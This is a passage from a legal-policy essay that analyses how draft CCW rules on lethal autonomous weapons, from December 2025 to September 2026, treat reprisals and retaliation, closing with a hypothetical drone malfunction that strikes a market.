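But the Russian drone may not have been a reply. Russia had reportedly used thermite in Syria in 2012 and at Bakhmut in May 2023, so its troops may have just seen a better way to deliver a weapon they already had. This history would also have complicated a promise not to use thermite first. Ukraine could have cited Bakhmut as the first use, and Russia could have answered that spraying thermite from a drone was new. Armies that fly similar drones could copy an autonomous function at least as fast, because much of the change would be in software.

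### What the December 2025 draft bans

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's draft of 18 December 2025 is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems.) It contains three bans on use:

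| Paragraph | What it prohibits | "In all circumstances"? |
|---|---|---|
| III.1 | using systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot otherwise comply with IHL | yes |
| III.2 | using systems whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | no |
| III.3 | making civilians or civilian objects the object of attack | no |

The draft does not mention reprisals, although the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, Amended Protocol II, does. As Casey-Maslen points out in the Lieber Institute series, Article 3(7) of that protocol prohibits directing mines at civilians "in all circumstances", including in reprisal. The protocol on incendiary weapons also bans attacks on civilians "in all circumstances" but does not name reprisals. The draft's ban on attacking civilians follows the incendiary protocol almost word for word but omits "in all circumstances".

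A government that wanted to use autonomous weapons against civilians in reprisal could argue that the draft does not forbid it, because the drafters wrote "in all circumstances" into one paragraph and omitted it two paragraphs later, and because states had named reprisals in 1996 when they wanted to exclude them. Additional Protocol I already bans such reprisals, so its parties could not use this argument, except perhaps Britain, which has a reservation. The United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye, which are not parties, could use it. Probably nobody intended this effect, since most of the draft restates existing law.

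It is also uncertain whether "in all circumstances" excludes reprisals by itself. The judges in *Kupreškić* relied on the same words in the Geneva Conventions when they held that humanitarian duties do not depend on reciprocity. Taken literally, the words exclude reprisals just as "never under any circumstances" does. But the mines protocol also names reprisals, so a lawyer defending a reprisal could argue that the general phrase was not enough.

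The draft's references to IHL also bring in that law's exceptions, unless the drafters exclude them. Under paragraph III.5, states may use autonomous weapons only "in accordance with IHL". Because IHL includes the customary law of reprisals, a government that had met every condition for a reprisal could claim that its otherwise forbidden attack was in accordance with IHL.

### What changed before the report of September 2026

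The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records their argument on 3 September over the opening words of the first ban, by then paragraph 31. Russia wanted to replace "prohibited in all circumstances" with "must not be used". It said the change was stylistic and would not alter the meaning, and the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, agreed. India asked to delete "in all circumstances" so that the text would match the basic rules in Protocol I.

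Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru defended the existing wording. They wanted a "two-tier" instrument that prohibits some systems and regulates the rest, and they thought a clear "prohibited" expressed this best. Several pointed out that the CCW's preamble also refers to prohibition. That supports keeping the verb, but the preamble's passage does not contain "in all circumstances".

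None of the nine delegations that spoke on the paragraph mentioned reprisals, but the words that Russia and India wanted to remove are the ones that most clearly rule them out. The Russian phrase, "must not be used", would still be a ban, but a state could argue, as Casey-Maslen does about blinding lasers, that an ordinary ban leaves room for reprisals against enemy soldiers. The phrase already had a precedent in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a resolution under which any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL "must not be used".

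The group adopted its report by consensus late on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye had listed paragraphs 31 and 32 a few hours earlier among the formulations "expressed as must". The verb Russia wanted therefore seems to have been adopted, at least in paragraph 31, though the Turkish statement does not show whether "in all circumstances" was also removed. Türkiye also placed the rule on legal reviews in paragraph 37. It had been in paragraph 38 the day before, so an earlier paragraph must have been deleted or merged with another overnight. The United States had objected on 3 September to paragraphs 32 and 33, which corresponded to the second and third bans in the December draft.

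The chair presented the adopted text to a preparatory committee the following week. His summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers the definition of the weapons, the application of IHL, human judgement, risk reduction, and accountability. It does not mention retaliation. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

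Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that each "must" in the report reflects existing obligations and binds a state only as far as that state is already bound. It added that it did not accept these formulations as customary law. On that reading, the report does not change the law of reprisals for any state.

For retaliation, one deletion matters more than the changes in wording. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing "countermeasures", here meaning technical defences rather than the peacetime legal remedy. On 3 September the chair removed the whole paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should"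 might weaken existing obligations. Germany, Chile, Austria and others regretted the deletion, and Germany said for the record that it still considers the subject an integral part of future negotiations.

Without that paragraph, the text has the same gap as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas but let states keep it. States that may keep a weapon they are banned from using can retaliate in kind immediately, and they have reason to keep it ready in case an enemy does the same.

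### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Two states cannot tell whether one has broken a ban unless they agree on what the ban covers. The report of September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts were stricter and required the components to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have met that requirement, because the battery can fire without it.

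Sari's main concern is networks. In a modern system, one sensor may detect a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and these roles may change from one hour to the next. It is not always possible to say in advance which combination of parts counts as an autonomous weapon. If a rule depended on who used such a weapon first, a state could become the first user without having decided to.

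According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded two further understandings before the report was adopted. The first is that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do, so a drone that a pilot flies from start to finish would seem to be covered if it could also attack alone. The second distinguishes a class of targets, such as any tank in an area, from a specific group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as one particular formation. A system that chooses its own targets within a class is covered, which implies that a system sent against one identified formation may not be. An enemy that recovered a drone's wreckage would struggle to tell which instruction the drone had received, because that information is in the attacker's mission files.

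### Human judgement and control

Much of the negotiation has concerned how much control people must have over these weapons. The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take, including limiting the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, preventing a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and making sure that people can deactivate it in time.

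By September the wording had become weaker in places. On 3 September Sri Lanka objected that the new words "as feasible" in the paragraph on human judgement turned a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, feared that states would pick and choose among the measures. Russia holds that each state should decide for itself how to exercise control. Türkiye stated that the text does not require constant direct human control, and that a weapon may act within limits a person has authorised beforehand, including to protect itself.

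Self-protection systems come closest to automatic retaliation. A ship or vehicle that fires back at whatever fires on it is not carrying out a reprisal, because it is attacking an enemy that is attacking it. But if two such systems face each other and one detects a shot that nobody fired, they could exchange real fire before any officer knew. The false detection is like mistaking cooperation for defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, except that nobody has time to forgive the apparent defection before the next move.

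A rule on human control is also awkward to enforce by reprisal. Suppose one army lets its drones attack without the supervision a treaty requires, and the other responds by removing supervision from its own drones. The second army must keep its reprisal proportionate and stop as soon as the enemy complies, but it cannot reliably do either without the control it has given up. A different kind of response, such as refusing to share accident reports, would be easier to stop.

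Most of the measures on control are worded as things states "should" do. Even if a treaty kept that wording, ignoring the measures would not be a breach, so an enemy would have no grounds for a reprisal.

### The ICRC's additional rules

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, the ICRC supported the text as a basis for negotiations and asked for two additions. One would ban, "in all circumstances", the development and use of systems that strike in response to the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. (The Ottawa Convention defines an anti-personnel mine in similar terms.) The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

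The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine realistic fighting in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. For objects, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day and then goes back to its route. Unlike a warship, the bus changes status, so a system programmed to attack it as a military objective may strike after it has become civilian again.

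The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would change the law of retaliation more than anything in the September report. The report would forbid systems that cannot comply with IHL, which are already unlawful. The ICRC's ban would forbid a weapon even when it hit an enemy soldier whom the attacker could lawfully have shot with a rifle. An army under attack from drones that hunt its infantry would want to use the same drones, and it would have a traditional legal argument for doing so, because the remaining right of reprisal covers using forbidden weapons on enemy soldiers.

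The ICRC's wording, "in all circumstances", presumably excludes that argument, but its paper does not discuss retaliation. Its ban on development would make retaliation in kind harder in practice, because an army that had built no such drones could not copy the enemy's within a week. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would also restrict retaliation, because bridges and power stations usually become military objectives through their use or location. A state could not then send autonomous weapons against them, even when an ordinary air strike would be lawful.

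### Two more years

Campaigners and many governments wanted the CCW's review conference in November 2026 to open negotiations on a treaty. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September report did not reflect all the experts' progress but was a good enough basis for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to the legal news service Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them.

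The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that IHL already governs these weapons, and had told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" but spoke of a glass "half full or half empty". Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

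The choice between binding and voluntary rules affects how states may retaliate, a point the governments did not discuss in public. If a state breaks a treaty, its enemy can break the same treaty in return only under the strict conditions for a reprisal, if at all. A voluntary norm creates no legal obligation, so if one state ignores it, its enemy may do the same at once and without warning. An American-style set of voluntary norms would in effect let every state play tit-for-tat, within the limits of existing law. Defenders of voluntary norms can reply that this is realistic, and that a norm the major powers observe as long as others do is better than a treaty they never join.

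### Four ways to deal with retaliation in the text

Neither the December draft nor the ICRC's paper proposes anything on retaliatory use, and no delegation did so when the experts went through the bans on 3 September. The drafters who start work in 2027 can choose among four models from existing law. The models differ on whether a state could use a banned autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers in reply to a breach, and on whether it could send autonomous weapons against civilians in reprisal.

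| Wording | Banned weapon against soldiers | Autonomous attack on civilians |
|---|---|---|
| silence on reprisals | arguably allowed, under the customary conditions | barred for parties to Protocol I, disputed for others |
| a clause protecting civilians from reprisals | same as silence | barred for every party |
| "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon | barred | barred with the banned weapons, otherwise same as silence |
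| no first use | allowed once the enemy has used the weapon | left to other law |

A text that does not mention reprisals would be the easiest to agree on. States have disagreed about reprisals since the 1970s, and a forum that needs consensus could lose a useful text by reopening the dispute. Silence also leaves the strict customary conditions in force. Its supporters could add, with Sofaer, that an enemy has more reason to obey the law when it does not know how its victim will respond. But if the text is silent, a victim that stays within customary law and one that has abandoned the rule could both claim to be complying with the text.

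A clause against reprisals on civilians has the best precedent, because the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye all accepted one for mines in 1996. Drafters would only need to add "in all circumstances" and "by way of reprisals" to the December draft's ban on attacking civilians. This would place little burden on armies and would protect the civilians of states outside Protocol I. If any of the five governments objected, it would have to explain why it opposed a promise it had already made about mines. The clause would not stop them from using ordinary bombs in reprisal, but the 1996 protocol has the same limit.

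A promise "never under any circumstances" to use a weapon holds even if the enemy uses it first, so states need not argue about who did. A law-abiding army gives up nothing by making this promise about systems that cannot comply with IHL, since it has no lawful use for them. It gives up much more if the ban extends to drones that hunt soldiers, because a state that kept its promise could lose troops to an enemy that did not. Such a ban would also be more credible if the drafters restored the paragraph on making and stockpiling. Russia and the United States are unlikely to join a consensus on all this, so the states that want it may have to write their own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did, and accept that the main military powers will stay outside.

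A no-first-use pledge suits a weapon that states will keep regardless of what they promise. It gives an army that values autonomous drones a reason to hold back, without requiring a frightened government to be the only one that lacks them. Britain and Germany kept such a pledge about gas throughout the Second World War, though neither much wanted to use gas. The definition adopted in September would make a pledge on autonomous drones fragile. If the pledge covered any drone capable of autonomy, attacking with a piloted drone could count as first use even if its autonomous mode was off. If it covered only attacks that a drone carried out alone, investigators would have to prove how the drone had chosen its target.

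A treaty could combine the models by using "never under any circumstances" for systems that have no lawful use. It would still need the clause on civilians, because an army can also attack a town with an otherwise lawful autonomous weapon.

### A sensor fault in a market

Suppose that A and B are at war and both have joined Protocol I without reservations. A treaty with the three bans of the December draft is also in force. A launches twenty autonomous drones to attack armoured vehicles near the front. Because of a faulty heat sensor, three of them mistake the stoves and vans of a market in B for tanks and kill forty people. B's government considers a reply.

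A's drone units, launch sites and control stations are lawful targets, so B can attack them the same night with lawful autonomous weapons of its own. B needs the law of reprisals only if it wants to do something otherwise forbidden.

A reprisal requires a prior breach, and a malfunction may not be one. The December draft does not address this. Under the International Law Commission's general rules, whether a state must have been at fault depends on the particular obligation. A did not direct its attack at civilians, because it sent the drones after tanks. It may have broken the ban on systems whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, but that depends on what A knew. If its tests had shown that the sensor confused stoves with engines, A broke the ban when it launched the drones, and would have done so even if they had all missed. If careful testing had found nothing, the deaths were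 probably an accident and not a violation. The Naulilaa arbitrators rejected Germany's plea of reprisal partly because the deaths there came from a misunderstanding.

B could fairly object that A holds the test records and can call any crime a fault. The draft requires states to investigate incidents that may involve violations, but only through internal mechanisms, and A would not have to show B the results. A's later conduct is better evidence. Its account is believable if it grounds the drones and explains the fault. But if it keeps flying them unrepaired, it does so knowing what they do, and a second strike on a market would give B much stronger grounds for a reprisal than the first.

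Governments could settle some of this before a war. The UN's disarmament research institute scheduled four workshops during the September session where delegates would work through battlefield scenarios, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). A useful addition would be a scenario in which a malfunction kills civilians and the other side wants to retaliate.

If there was a breach, B's reprisal must aim to end it. The reprisal might push A to ground the drones or test them better, though it cannot repair a sensor. If A has already grounded them, B has nothing left to achieve and is not permitted to retaliate.

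B may also carry out the reprisal only as a last resort, after demanding that A stop using the drones, warning it of the consequences and allowing time for an answer. A neutral state or the ICRC could carry the message. At Anzio, a message from one commander to another was enough to keep an accidental release of gas from starting a gas war. But the thermite drones of 2024 suggest that troops may copy a weapon before their governments have sent a protest.

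Proportionality would limit the harm B could do, and Protocol I prohibits B's most obvious choice, a strike on a market in A. That leaves using a forbidden weapon against A's soldiers. The December draft would bar B from using an inherently indiscriminate system if "in all circumstances" excludes reprisals. Even if the phrase does not exclude them, B would have trouble confining the system's harm to soldiers. A drone that cannot distinguish a stove from a tank endangers any civilians nearby, so B could hardly use it lawfully except at sea or in empty country.

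B's cabinet would have to consider this incident before approving the operation, so a standing instruction to the drones would not be enough. B would also have to announce the attack as a reprisal and be able to call the drones back if A complied. B's drones may have faulty sensors too, especially if both armies buy the same commercial parts. If one of them hit a clinic, A would have good reason to believe that B had done it on purpose.

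After the first strike, B almost certainly has no right of reprisal. It can still attack A's drone bases, demand that A ground the fleet, publish what its investigators find in the wreckage and seek compensation. It can also tell A publicly how it will respond if the drones come back.
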